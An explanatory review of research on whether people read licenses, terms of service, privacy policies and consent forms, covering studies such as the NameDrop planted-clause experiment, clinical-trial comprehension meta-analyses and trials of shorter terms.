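Of the 3,534 shoppers who began to check out, six had opened a license. Even without an estimate of support costs, this suggests that a seller should be willing to spend at most 0.17% of the price on better terms for everybody to keep those six. The median price of the retailers' main products was about $64, so the limit is 11 cents per customer.

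This calculation is convincing for expensive terms such as support and warranties, but weaker for terms that cost the seller very little. Bakos and colleagues concede that a fairer clause on resolving disputes might cost only 0.1% of the price, in which case a few readers could in theory be enough to secure it. However, they doubt that a company would rewrite its contract for one customer in a thousand.

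Some readers almost certainly buy despite bad terms, so assuming that all of them would walk away favors the theory. Of the 49 people who viewed at least five pages and opened a license, six (12%) began checking out, compared with about 9% of the shoppers who didn't open one. With only 49 people, the difference means little, but opening the license clearly didn't scare most buyers away. Marotta-Wurgler also found later that people who opened a license bought equally often however one-sided it was. If sellers don't lose readers by offering harsh terms, they have even less reason to improve them.

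None of this proves that software licenses were unfair, since the browsing records can't test whether concern for their reputations keeps sellers in check.

### How far the result extends

The study covers one market in one month of 2007. In an interview with NYU Law, Marotta-Wurgler limits the conclusion about the informed minority to "this market" and calls for closer study of other markets. People might well read a mortgage or a lease more carefully, because more money is at stake. But software was a favorable place to look for readers, because the license determines what a buyer may do with the product and comparing sellers online takes only a few clicks.

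A bigger limitation is that buyers could complete their purchases without seeing the license. Bakos and colleagues deliberately left out companies that used clickwraps, which make customers click "I agree" at checkout, either below the license text or next to a link to it. That was reasonable for measuring how many people choose to open a document, but the figure of one or two in a thousand doesn't apply to clickwraps, or to the screen many buyers see later, when they install the program and have to accept the license before it will run.

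### Putting the license in front of people

*Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler's follow-up study of software shoppers, compared licenses presented as clickwraps with those presented as browsewraps. The American Law Institute had recently recommended that sellers disclose their licenses more prominently and ask for explicit agreement, in the hope that more people would read them. The clickwraps were about 0.36 percent more likely to be viewed.

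If the increase is in percentage points, asking shoppers to agree to the terms led between three and four more per thousand to view them. If it is a relative increase, the effect was far smaller. Either way, disclosure alone did little to get shoppers to read the terms.

The WeConnect trial tested stronger encouragement to open the guidelines. In the basic version, 3.0% of participants opened them at some point. Adding a friendly message at sign-up about keeping everyone safe made no significant difference, and neither did renaming the guidelines "Dos and Don'ts". The opening rate rose when a prompt interrupted people later, while they were scrolling through posts. It reached 7.3% when the prompt repeated the safety message and 9.2% when it repeated the new name.

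A well-timed interruption can double or triple the number of people who open a document, but more than nine in ten people still don't. The Behavioural Insights Team also recorded whether participants reported or shared posts that broke the rules, and found no significant difference between the groups. But the prompts led only about five people in a hundred to open the guidelines, so even a large effect on those five would barely change the group's average. The result therefore isn't strong evidence that the guidelines are useless to people who read them.

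Installation screens show the license to every user. In *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, Sauro examined the logs of about 2,500 people who had installed consumer software and agreed to give its maker feedback. The median time on the license screen was six seconds. Assuming that the license takes at least two minutes to read, Sauro estimated that at most 8% of users had read it in full.

The true share was probably much lower. If these licenses were about as long as those of the online retailers, a person would have to read more than 1,100 words per minute to finish one in two minutes, which is too fast to understand it well.

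The design of a page can change how many people see a document from almost nobody to everybody, but it seems to have much less effect on how many read it.

### Trained to accept

Six seconds is about long enough to recognize a license agreement and find the agree button. People may have learned to do this automatically after years of having to agree to dialogs before they could continue.

In *Trained to Accept?*, a field experiment published in 2010, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed a consent dialog to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool and varied the wording of the request and the buttons. Users agreed more often when the dialog looked more like a license agreement. Fewer agreed when the request was polite or when the buttons made it clear that the decision was voluntary. More than half of the users took less than eight seconds, which the researchers called "clearly too short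 to read the entire notice" (quoted in Sauro).

This is better evidence of habit than Plaut and Bartlett's questionnaires because it shows what a large number of real users did when only the presentation changed. Someone who considered the request itself should have given the same answer in every version. But a dialog that resembles a license also looks compulsory, so some users may have agreed because its appearance led them to conclude, wrongly, that they had no choice, rather than out of habit.

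In this experiment, the familiar signs of a legal document made people more willing to agree. That is a problem for anyone who wants a formal-looking approval screen to make people more careful.

### Quick clicks and cookie banners

A quick click can still be an informed one, and cookie banners are the clearest example. They ask visitors to accept or refuse cookies, small files that websites store on a person's device and often use to track what the person does online. The question is much the same on every site, so somebody who has already thought about tracking and decided to refuse it can press "reject" within a second, without reading a word.

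In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 67% of American adults said they had declined or turned off cookies or other tracking to protect their privacy. In 2001, only 25% of the internet users surveyed by Culnan and Milne had set their computer or browser to reject cookies. The questions are too different to measure the change, since the 2023 figure also includes people who refused a banner on a single website. The 67% also doesn't show how often people refuse, because it includes both people who reject every banner and people who have rejected one in five years.

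Clicks on "accept" are harder to interpret. One visitor may accept because she doesn't mind tracking, and another because she dislikes it but thinks refusing is pointless. The second attitude is probably common, since Pew Research Center found that 61% of Americans doubted that anything they do would make much difference to their privacy. A third visitor may not know what a cookie is. All three could click within a second, and their clicks would look identical in a log.

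Even a visitor with firm views knows only about tracking in general, not which companies will receive her data from this site or how long they will keep it. Following a fixed rule can replace reading when the documents are nearly alike, but it fails when one contains an unusual term. To find out whether people would notice such a term, researchers have to put one in the document and then ask people what they agreed to.

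## Staged sign-ups with absurd clauses and eye tracking

The best-known planted clause claimed the first-born child of anyone who joined NameDrop, a fictitious social network. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016) reports a study that presented the clause to 543 undergraduates, followed by a second version with older adults.

The students thought they were evaluating a new site before its launch. A "quick join" option let them agree to the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% used it. The terms of service had no such shortcut, so every student saw them. 97% of students accepted the policy and 93% accepted the terms. By the researchers' count, 98% missed the planted clauses.

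Both of these clauses were in the terms. One allowed NameDrop to share users' data with employers and with the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the US government. The other, which the law professor Jeff Sovern quotes in a blog post, made each user's first-born child the company's property. For users without children, it stayed in force until 2050.

Nine students (1.7%) raised concerns about the first-born clause. Sovern, working from an early draft, writes that all 543 students, including those nine, signed up. In the published paper, 7% of students refused the terms, so some of the nine may have refused.

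The median time spent on the terms was 14 seconds, enough to read about 55 words at average speed. The terms were 4,316 words long, according to IBTimes UK. Students who refused the terms spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted, which works out at roughly 135 seconds against 45. Even in 135 seconds, an average reader would finish only about an eighth of the text.

In a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner with the same title, Obar (2016) quotes students' comments. One wanted to sign up "as quick as possible" to keep up with friends. Another called it a hassle to deal with boring privacy pages when the site was for something more interesting. Obar concludes that shorter or simpler policies won't be enough, because people see the whole process as an obstacle to what they came for. But students who felt more overloaded by information tended to read the terms less, so the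 amount of text probably mattered too.

### The kidney clause

For the second experiment, in June 2017, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch recruited 500 Americans aged 50 to 86 from a paid survey panel. After feedback that the first-born clause should change for this age group, they replaced it with a clause that claimed a kidney. Under this clause, users had six months to have the kidney removed at their own expense. Anyone with fewer than two working kidneys owed a substitute, such as a hand or an eyeball.

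The privacy policy contained two more believable clauses. One let NameDrop turn on a user's camera or microphone at any time without further notice. The other let it share data with the NSA and with companies that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place.

| | Students | Adults aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 543 | 500 |
| Skipped the privacy policy | 74% | 77.6% |
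| Average time on the policy, if opened | 73 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Average time on the terms | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Median time on the terms | 14 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Accepted the policy | 97% | 91.4% |
| Accepted the terms | 93% | 83.4% |
| Mentioned the child or kidney clause | 9 people | 4 people |

The older adults kept the terms open for longer and refused them more than twice as often, but the broad pattern is the same.

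The acceptance rate for the privacy policy is a little misleading, because skipping the policy counted as accepting it. Of the 112 older adults who opened it, 43 (38%) refused, compared with roughly one in ten of the students who opened it.

These results don't establish that people refuse a policy because of what they see in it. Half of the older adults who opened the policy left within about 24 seconds, and those who refused had spent no longer on it than those who accepted. Wary people may be more likely both to open a policy and to refuse it, whatever it contains. The students who refused did read for longer, but caution could explain both the longer reading and the refusal.

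### What a missed clause shows

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch infer that the 496 older adults (99.2%) who didn't mention the kidney clause probably didn't notice it. The evidence doesn't support a figure that high.

Two people coded a sample of the participants' written concerns and agreed almost perfectly, so the coding was reliable. But some participants may have noticed the kidney clause without listing it as a concern. Anyone who took it for a joke had no reason to list it, and the 83 people who had just refused the terms might have thought they had already made their objection clear. If all 83 had spotted the clause, the share who missed it could be 83% rather than 99%.

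A control group would have narrowed this range. If some participants had seen the same terms without the kidney clause, the difference in refusals would have shown roughly how many people the clause put off. But all 500 got the clause, so nobody knows how many would have refused anyway.

Acceptance is even harder to interpret than silence. A participant who noticed the clause could safely have accepted it, because no court would enforce it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch think it unlikely that a company could ever legally demand an organ as payment. The instructions also said the account could be deleted after the review, and participants knew they were in a university study, which may have made them more trusting. UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox* (2016) reported that hundreds of students "agreed to give up their first-born child" in return for access to the site. They clicked a button accepting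 the terms, but it's very unlikely that any of them intended to give up a child.

Participants also had a practical reason to hurry. The whole survey took 23 minutes on average, and reading both NameDrop documents would have added between 42 and 71 minutes for the older adults. An older adult who read both would have needed roughly three to four times as long as the average participant, for a website they might never use again.

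The timing data avoid most of these problems and support a more modest conclusion. Reading the 4,741 words of the older adults' terms would take nearly five minutes even at 1,000 words per minute, about four times the average reading speed. Only 37 people (7.4%) kept the terms open for five minutes or more, so at least nine in ten didn't read them in full, whatever they thought of the kidney clause. The longest visit lasted almost 21 minutes, long enough to read everything at an ordinary speed.

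The timing can't show how many people noticed the clause while scrolling. A phrase like "human kidneys" stands out in a contract, and a person can notice it without reading much else. The true share who noticed is therefore above 0.8%, but the experiment can't establish how far above.

Absurd clauses are easier to spot than the terms people have reason to worry about, such as a limit on liability, so someone who overlooks a demand for a kidney would probably overlook the limit too. But absurd clauses are also easier to dismiss as a joke.

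The more realistic clauses avoid that problem, but some participants may have read about the data sharing and not mentioned it because they assumed that every social network does it. One older adult mentioned the camera and microphone, and nobody mentioned the NSA. Only 112 participants had opened the policy, so most had no chance to notice either clause. Another 43 people, or 8.6% of the whole sample, expressed general concerns about privacy or data, and some of them may have had these clauses in mind.

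Companies and campaigners have planted absurd clauses as publicity stunts, but these provide only anecdotes. Consumerist's *Study* (2016) mentions a British retailer whose customers signed over their immortal souls in 2010. The retailer was Gamestation, a video game chain. In London, security researchers offered free Wi-Fi to anyone who would assign them a first-born child "for the duration of eternity", and six people signed up, according to a news report on the blog PogoWasRight. It is impossible to say whether six is a lot without knowing how many people saw the offer and turned it down.

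The software company PC Pitstop reportedly hid an offer of money in its license agreement, and nobody claimed it for months. This stunt was better designed in one respect, because a reward gives people who notice the clause a reason to say so, although a suspicious reader might still take it for a hoax. Researchers have tried something similar with consent forms, hiding instructions that a reader has to carry out visibly.

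### Sixteen minutes and sixteen seconds

The older adults also reported how long they had spent on real services' documents when signing up. For privacy policies, the average was more than 16 minutes for Facebook and Instagram and about 15 for Twitter and YouTube. For terms of service, it was 12 or 13 minutes.

The whole group spent an average of about 16 seconds on NameDrop's privacy policy, counting the 388 people who skipped it as zero.

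NameDrop resembled LinkedIn, a professional networking site, and may not have interested many people near retirement, but a lack of interest could hardly explain a difference between 16 seconds and 16 minutes. Sixteen minutes would also be an odd amount of time to spend on most policies, because it is far longer than a glance but often too short to finish the document.

Participants' descriptions of their habits were off in the same direction. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked whether they often click "JOIN" without reading the terms of service. Of the 500, 242 said they do so often or sometimes, 185 indicated that they don't, and 73 gave no clear answer. One participant wrote, "I read everything before I join." Yet 388 had just agreed to NameDrop's privacy policy without opening it. Even if that included everyone who admitted the habit or gave no clear answer, at least 73 people skipped the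 policy and then indicated that they don't join without reading the terms.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch call these gaps examples of the privacy paradox, in which people say they care about privacy but act as if they don't. Cofone (2026) uses an online field experiment to dispute this idea in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*. He argues that the behavior only appears inconsistent, and that deep uncertainty about the risks drives it.

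That could explain why someone who values privacy would accept a policy unread, since she has no good way to judge what she would gain by reading it. But it doesn't explain why she would remember reading for 16 minutes. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch mention poor memory and embarrassment, which are more likely explanations.

### Behind a link or on the page

About a quarter of NameDrop's participants opened the privacy policy. In other staged tests the share was often much lower.

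Victoria Groom and Ryan Calo (2011) asked 120 people to try out a fake search engine. According to Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, none of them clicked the link to its privacy policy. This result is imprecise, because even if 2.5% of people in general would click such a link, a group of 120 would produce no clicks about one time in twenty. One version of the search engine also had no privacy policy, so probably fewer than 120 people had a link to click.

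When other researchers repeated the test with more than 3,200 people in Germany, Italy, Poland and the UK, three of them opened the policy. Roughly nine in ten said afterward that they hadn't noticed a link. However, nobody in these tests had to accept the policy. They were searching for answers to quiz questions, and a link in the corner of the page was irrelevant to their task.

The control group in Ofcom's WeConnect trial went through something closer to a real sign-up. The Behavioural Insights Team gave these 693 people an ordinary sign-up page with a link to the community guidelines, and later a settings icon that led to the same place. Fifteen people opened the guidelines at sign-up and six through the icon, a total of 3.0%. The true rate may be slightly lower, because the researchers had already removed people who failed attention checks or rushed through the trial. Afterward, only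 46% of the control group could say that WeConnect had rules.

Across all versions of the trial, the most common reason for not opening the guidelines was assuming they would be the same as on other platforms (36%). Another 30% said they hadn't realized they could open them. Only 14% thought the guidelines would take too long to read, whereas 65% in Ofcom's survey gave length as a reason for not opening full terms and conditions. The difference may be because community guidelines sound short.

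| Test | People | How they could open the document | Share who opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groom and Calo | 120 | Link on a search page | 0% |
| WeConnect, control group | 693 | Link at sign-up, or settings icon | 3.0% |
| Steinfeld, link group | 64 | Link beside a checkbox | just over 20% |
| NameDrop, older adults | 500 | One of two buttons | 22.4% |
| NameDrop, students | 543 | Alternative to "quick join" | 26% |

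The differences probably have a lot to do with how prominent the option to read was. The older adults on NameDrop had to choose between two buttons, one to sign up and one to read the policy. Real sites rarely make reading as prominent as signing up, so in this respect NameDrop probably made people look more diligent than they are. Critics might suspect the opposite bias in staged sign-ups, since people may read less when nothing is at stake. But the browsing records of software shoppers show only one or two openings per thousand, a lower rate than any of these figures except Groom and Calo's.

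The third row comes from an eye-tracking experiment that Nili Steinfeld ran in 2013 and published in 2016. One group saw a 451-word privacy policy on the page, with a checkbox for agreeing to it. The other group saw only the checkbox and a link to the policy. Almost 80% of the link group ticked the box without clicking the link, according to the summary by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch. The group that saw the policy on the page looked at it for close to a minute.

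A minute is about half the time an average reader would need for 451 words, which is a lot of reading by the standards of this research. The median older adult spent 32 seconds on NameDrop's terms, enough to read less than 3% of the text. Those terms were also shown by default, so showing people the document can't fully explain the difference.

The obvious difference is that NameDrop's terms were more than ten times as long as Steinfeld's policy. People may keep reading when they can see the end of a document, but give up after the first paragraph when they face 4,741 words. Among other differences, Steinfeld's participants probably knew that a camera was following their eyes, which would encourage anyone to look at the text a little longer.

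## Whether people read consent forms for research and medical treatment

Most volunteers in online research agree to the consent form too quickly to have read it. Patients facing surgery or a clinical trial say they read much more, and staff usually explain the form to them. But researchers have mostly timed the volunteers and asked the patients whether they read the form, so the difference between the two groups' reading is probably smaller than it appears.

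### Seconds on an online form

The preprint *Participants Do Not Read Consent Forms in Online Studies* covers seven online studies with 7,378 participants from three panels. Between 6% and 8.9% of them could plausibly have read the consent form, depending on how strict the criteria were, and 17.8% could plausibly have skimmed it. At least 73% didn't have time to do either.

Researchers usually judge whether someone could have read a form by whether they stayed on the page long enough to read it. In a University of Michigan genetic study, for example, the online consent document had 2,833 words. The researchers set the minimum at 566 seconds, assuming a fairly fast 300 words per minute. Of the 1,209 people who completed the study, 93% agreed in less time. The median was 53 seconds, and 23% agreed within ten seconds. At the average reading speed, the minimum would be almost 12 minutes, and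 probably even fewer people would have met it.

Staying long enough to read the form doesn't prove that someone read it. The Michigan researchers had also disguised a link near the end of the document, and only 2.5% of participants, about 30 people, found it. About 85 people stayed long enough to read everything, so at least 55 of them missed the link, though some may have read carefully and overlooked it because it was disguised. The timings could also slightly undercount readers, since anyone who opened the document twice might have read it properly the first time.

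In 2024 Parfenova, Niftulaeva and Carr reported similar timings for 1,283 participants in communication studies. Participants spent an average of 35.4 seconds on the consent form, long enough to read about 140 words. Neither the form's length nor its readability predicted how long they spent on it.

Participants didn't spend longer on longer forms, as they would have if many of them had read to the end. This suggests that people decide how much attention to give a form before they know much about it. It doesn't show that a very simple form would go unread, because these forms were hard to read. On average they required more than 13 years of schooling, about two years more than forms for medical trials.

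Skipping the form is often reasonable in this setting. Most online surveys carry little risk, participants can leave by closing the browser, and people who take part in studies every week know roughly what the form will contain. In the cost-benefit account, both the chance of finding something important and the value of finding it are small.

People still claim to read more than the time they spend would allow. In *Enhancing comprehension of online informed consent*, 39.1% of 749 American adults said they had read the whole form, more than four times the preprint's highest estimate. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in reading, because these participants knew the study was about consent forms and more than half were over 55. In the preprint's general-population data, older people were the only group more likely to read.

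Most people may open the information about a research study even when few go into detail. *Interactive Informed Consent* (Rowbotham, Astin and colleagues, 2013) describes an online survey that offered its 552 participants information at three levels of detail. While 77% opened the first, brief level, only 18% went on to the longer ones.

### A planted phrase about yellow pants

In a laboratory, someone hands participants the consent form, which should make it harder to ignore. Douglas, McGorray and Ewell tested this by adding the phrase "some researchers wear yellow pants" to consent forms for in-person experiments, then checking whether participants remembered the color.

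In the first study, most participants had not read the consent form thoroughly. In the second, the researchers put a phrase in different sections of the form. Participants were more likely to remember the phrase when it appeared in the first two sections, on the procedure and the risks, than in the later ones on benefits and confidentiality. Even when it appeared in the early sections, fewer than 70% remembered it.

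People should forget the color or guess yellow about equally often wherever the phrase appears, so neither easily explains the difference between sections. Either people stopped reading partway, or they read only the sections that mattered most to them. The study can't distinguish these explanations because the sections likely to matter most, on the procedure and risks, also came first.

The third study varied whether the researcher stayed in the room. Fewer participants remembered the color when the researcher left. People may read more carefully in front of someone who has just asked them to, or they may feel awkward about signing straight away.

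In *Uninformed Consent?*, Ripley, Hance and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments with 348 undergraduates, varying the content, format and delivery of the consent form. Students repeatedly failed to read it. Electronic delivery and a traditional layout each helped slightly. Ripley and colleagues suggest that students don't care much, want to save time or assume they already know what consent forms contain.

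Electronic delivery can have an advantage even though few people read forms online, because reading on a screen is different from reading alone at home. In *Using Multiple, Shorter Pages Does Not Improve Poor Consent Form Reading Rates*, Biery and Knepp (2022) found that laboratory participants were more likely than online participants to notice the experimental manipulation, though reading rates were low overall. Together with the yellow pants study, this suggests that supervision matters more than whether the form is on paper or on a screen.

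Signing a consent form can also mislead people about their rights. In a 1994 experiment by Mann, some participants signed a consent form and others read the consent statement on an information sheet with no signature line. Those who signed were more likely to think they had given up their right to sue the researcher, even though the form protected that right (described in Heider, Hartnett and colleagues, 2020, *Perceptions and understanding of research situations as a function of consent form*).

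### What patients say and what staff observe

The share of surgical patients who say they read the consent form varies widely between studies. In a 1993 study of 250 patients, summarized by Temple Health, 69% said they hadn't read the form before signing it. For *Does written informed consent adequately inform surgical patients?* (2019), Agozzino, Borrelli and colleagues interviewed 560 patients at nine Italian hospitals a few days after their operations. Of the 473 who said they had received a form, 51.8% said they had read it thoroughly, and 35.3% said they hadn't wanted to read it. In *How informed is informed consent?*, a study of 350 surgical patients in Nepal, more than three-quarters said they had read the form.

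The figure from Nepal can't be literally true, because only 69% of the patients were literate. Some patients may have had relatives read the form aloud to them, which would be a good way to learn what was in it. Others may have told the interviewer what they thought a good patient should say.

Cancer patients in Germany also seem to have overstated their reading. Tilch, Schranz and colleagues (2022), in *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials*, surveyed 82 patients who had joined clinical trials with consent material of 14 to 40 pages. Of these, 61 (74%) said they had read it completely. But 33 said they had needed no more than 15 minutes, and another six said they hadn't read it at all. That leaves 43 who might have taken longer, fewer than the 61 who said they had read everything.

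Fifteen minutes was probably too little time to read even the shortest of these documents, which had 14 pages. *Assessment of Length and Readability of Informed Consent Documents for COVID-19 Vaccine* examined forms from four vaccine trials, which averaged 8,333 words, or about 380 words per page. With that many words per page, 14 pages would take more than 22 minutes to read at average speed. The German pages may have had fewer words, but a patient reading at the same speed could finish 14 of them in 15 minutes only if they averaged about 255 words or fewer.

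Staff who watched people with the form saw much less reading than people reported when asked later. In *Observed behaviors of subjects during informed consent for an emergency department study* (2010), Baren and colleagues had research assistants observe 1,312 emergency patients who agreed to a survey about violence by a partner. After a spoken description of the study, 53% read any of the two-page form. Rowbotham and colleagues report that most of these readers took less than a minute.

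In a study by McNutt and colleagues, more than half of the women observed spent 30 seconds or less on the consent form after hearing a description of the research. In a study by Lee and colleagues, 73 people spent an average of two minutes on a 1,300-word form that would take about five and a half minutes to read at average speed. In a quiz right after they signed, about half were unaware of two or more of the risks.

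These times are much closer to the online timings than to what surgical patients report. But all three observational studies involved surveys or other research with fairly low stakes, so they don't show how long people spend on a form before an operation. *Patient Perception of Informed Consent and Its Associated Factors among Surgical Patients*, a study from Ethiopia, has more relevant evidence. It found that 96.2% of participants took less than five minutes to give consent, and 54.7% gave it just before the operation. Five minutes could be enough to read a short form, but not one of 1,300 words at an average reading speed.

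### What trial participants understand

Reading the form matters less if patients learn the important facts some other way. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) is the largest summary of what patients know. It is a meta-analysis of 103 studies of people who had joined clinical trials, or whose parents or guardians had agreed for them.

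| What participants understood | Share |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| At least one risk, which they could name | 54.9% |
| Placebo (a dummy treatment) | 53.3% |
| Randomization (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% |

Results varied widely between studies, and these averages are very uncertain. The true average for placebo, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 68%. Participants were also less likely to show that they understood the study's purpose or their freedom to withdraw when they had to answer in their own words, so lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions probably inflate some of the higher figures.

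Some of the lower figures may understate how much participants knew when they agreed, because a few researchers tested them years later and people forget. The later the test, the less likely participants were to be able to name a risk.

Nguyen and colleagues found no improvement in understanding over 30 years. They offer several possible reasons, including that trials have become more complex and that researchers haven't put enough effort into explaining them. They acknowledge that their analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect an improvement.

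A later review, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), reaches the gloomier conclusion that only a small minority of patients understood placebos, randomization and risks. But it covers just 14 studies, 12 of which were already in the 2015 meta-analysis, so it adds little independent evidence. The results also varied too widely for such a simple summary. The share of participants who understood randomization ranged from 10% to 96% across studies.

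People can greatly overestimate how well they understand a trial. In one of the 14 studies, Bertoli and colleagues tested 105 rheumatology patients in Argentina, of whom 83.5% recalled reading the whole consent form. About half rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high on the test. Similarly, 89% of the German cancer patients said they knew the purpose of their trial, but only 7% could correctly explain what a randomized trial is.

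### Conversation as a substitute for the form

Trial participants often know more than their reading habits would suggest, most likely because they learn from conversation. In the Italian hospitals, 93.9% of patients received spoken information in addition to the form, and nearly all of them found it understandable. Of the 135 patients who told Agozzino and colleagues that information had influenced their decision to have surgery, 90 credited mainly the conversation and three mainly the form.

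A patient who signs after a useful half-hour with a surgeon may therefore be better informed than one who has read the whole form alone. But the conversation can leave out information the form is meant to disclose. The Italian doctors told 92.8% of patients about the diagnosis, but only 53.6% about possible complications.

Purcaru, Preda and colleagues (2014), in *Informed Consent*, recorded the questions of 68 people whose doctors had invited them to join a clinical trial in Romania. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes and included time to read a brochure and talk to the investigator, yet 24 people (35.3%) asked nothing. Some may have understood everything, but Purcaru and colleagues suspect that many felt overwhelmed, weren't interested or thought that questioning a doctor was disrespectful.

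Talking with a doctor can also discourage patients from reading the form. Kisielewska, Kościołek and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of video-based incentive on patient willingness to read the informed consent*, asked Polish patients why they hadn't read the whole form before keyhole surgery. The most common reason was its length (30 of 92 answers), followed by the belief that the doctor had already told them everything (18).

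### Stakes, time or conversation

Patients seem to read and understand more than online volunteers, but they also have more at stake, more time with the form and someone to explain it. Most studies can't separate the effects of these three differences because they occur together.

Lack of time is probably not the main obstacle to reading. In Italy, 41.1% of patients received the form on the day of the operation, but only 6.6% said they had been too rushed to read it. People who get the form in advance may still read little of it. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, people joining a Japanese genetic study had the form before a health checkup, but only about half of those who consented said they had read at least half of it by the time of the checkup.

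The evidence on whether people read more when the stakes are higher is mixed. Among the Polish patients who went through the ordinary consent procedure, those who read the whole form were more anxious than those who didn't. Of the 15 who had never had surgery, 11 said they read the whole form, compared with 7 of the 38 who had. Both patterns fit the idea that people read when they feel they have something to lose. But experienced patients face real risks too, and they may skip the form because they think they know what is in it.

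Rowbotham and colleagues asked 90 people to imagine that they had cancer and were deciding whether to join a study of nerve damage from chemotherapy. Those given a paper consent form spent an average of 13.2 minutes on it, although nobody was going to enroll them. They knew that they would be tested the next day, and they had up to an hour for the session. So people can spend a long time on a consent form even when nothing medical is at stake, at least if they expect questions about it.

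The extra time didn't necessarily help. Patients who used the paper form answered 58% of the questions correctly the next day, and the time people spent on the form was not significantly related to their scores. Research professionals, most of them members of committees that review consent forms, did no better, answering 57% correctly. That comparison includes very few professionals, but it suggests that even people experienced with these documents can't be assumed to have understood a particular one without checking.

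The Polish study is the best test of whether patients will read more when the stakes stay the same. Half of its 102 patients watched a video lasting under two minutes that explained why the form mattered. Of those, 84% said they read the whole form, compared with 34% of the others. An effect this large is probably at least partly real. However, Kisielewska and colleagues relied on self-reports, and people who have just watched a video urging them to read are likely to say they did. They also assigned patients by alternate weeks rather than individually, which makes the comparison less reliable.

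Experiments can more easily isolate the effect of conversation, and they suggest that it improves understanding, though not always by much. Heider and colleagues gave some students simple spoken instructions and others a more detailed explanation, and the students given the detailed explanation remembered more. Nguyen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which longer discussions significantly improved trial participants' understanding. Fink and colleagues had some of the 575 surgical patients in a trial repeat back what they had heard. Those patients averaged 71.4% on a test, compared with 68.2% for the rest.

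Telling participants more can also make them remember less. In another experiment by Heider and colleagues, students who heard an explanation of their right to sue the researchers remembered their rights as participants less well than students who didn't.

Who explains a study may affect whether patients know they are in it. In 1982 Riecken and Ravich interviewed research patients in American veterans' hospitals, all of whom had signed consent forms on file. Of these patients, 28% didn't know they were in a study. This was more common when the investigator had left the explanation entirely to someone else.

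## What happens when the document is made shorter or simpler

People are more likely to open a document if they expect it to be short, and more of them say they read a short one to the end. But shortening a document rarely changes whether they agree, and it usually improves their understanding only slightly unless someone has also picked out the key facts.

### Four versions of the same terms

*Study on consumers’ attitudes towards Terms and Conditions (T&Cs)* (Elshout, Elsen and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest experiments on length, which took place in 12 European countries with about 1,000 people in each. In one experiment, participants ordered a jacket from NovaTrend, an invented online shop, and had to scroll through its terms before accepting them. Legal experts had written four versions of the terms, and each participant saw one at random.

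| Version | Words in English | Said they read it all | Average time on page | Quiz score out of 3 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and complex | about 1,990 | 10.5% | 69 seconds | 1.30 | 89.1% |
| Short and complex | about 650 | 15.0% | 42 seconds | 1.33 | 91.3% |
| Short and simple | about 445 | 21.8% | 37 seconds | 1.36 | 91.4% |
| Extremely short and simple | about 310 | 26.5% | 36 seconds | 1.39 | 88.9% |

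These figures cover 9,956 people and leave out the UK, which the researchers analyzed separately. Many participants saw a translation, so the word count will have varied a little.

The share of people who said they read everything rose by 16 percentage points from the longest version of the terms to the shortest, but the share who said they read nothing fell only from 24.2% to 19.6%. Most of the change came from people who would otherwise have scanned the text, so shorter terms seem mainly to help people who would have looked at them anyway.

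The timings make the increase in full reading more believable. People who claimed to have read all of the longest version spent an average of 127 seconds on it, enough to read about 500 of its 1,990 words at average speed. Those who claimed to have read all of the shortest version spent 70 seconds, enough for about 280 of its 310 words. Most of the claims about the longest version therefore can't be true. If many of those about the shortest version are true, as the timings allow, full reading increased by a larger factor than the self-reports suggest.

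The improvement in understanding was statistically significant but tiny. The average score rose from 1.30 to 1.39, or about one extra correct answer for every 11 people. The quiz used true-or-false statements, so random guessing would have averaged 1.5, more than any of the four groups scored. Even people who said they had read everything averaged only 1.62.

One of the statements may have been unfair. Elshout and colleagues list "The contract is governed by the law applicable in my country" as false. The terms applied the law of the country where the shop had its main office, so someone buying from a shop in her own country could have read that clause carefully and answered "true". This might explain why people scored higher when the shop was foreign (1.41 against 1.28), even though those terms were in English. The statement might also have hidden part of the benefit of the shorter versions.

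The experiment can't fully separate the effect of shorter text from that of plainer language. Plain wording takes up less space, so the "short and simple" version was about a third shorter than the "short and complex" one.

People found the shorter versions less frustrating, trusted them slightly more and were no more likely to feel that relevant information was missing. Elshout and colleagues take this last result as a sign that short terms can convey the message equally well. But people can't easily tell that a clause is missing if they have never seen it. The two complex versions promised to refund the cost of returning a product if the customer used the shop's return documents. The two simple versions left that promise out, so even a customer who read every word would not have known about it.

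People were also poor judges of their own understanding, since how difficult they found the terms was unrelated to their quiz scores.

### Telling people how long reading will take

Before ordering the jacket, the same participants had ordered jeans from another invented shop, where the terms were behind a link. With an ordinary link, 9.4% opened the terms. When a note said that reading them takes less than five minutes, 19.8% opened them. A logo from a consumer organization saying the terms were fair made no difference to how many people opened them.

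The note also seems to have encouraged people to spend longer on the terms. Those who opened them after seeing the note spent an average of 38 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for those who opened them without a note. The terms had roughly 600 words, so 38 seconds was enough to read about a quarter of them.

British researchers later found an effect of about the same size. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) covers six experiments for the UK government. In one, 1,832 people saw a retailer's sign-up page with a button leading to its privacy policy. About 16% opened the policy when the button had ordinary wording, and about 33% did when it was tagged "5 min read". A warning that this was the last chance to read the policy before signing up raised the rate less, to about 23%.

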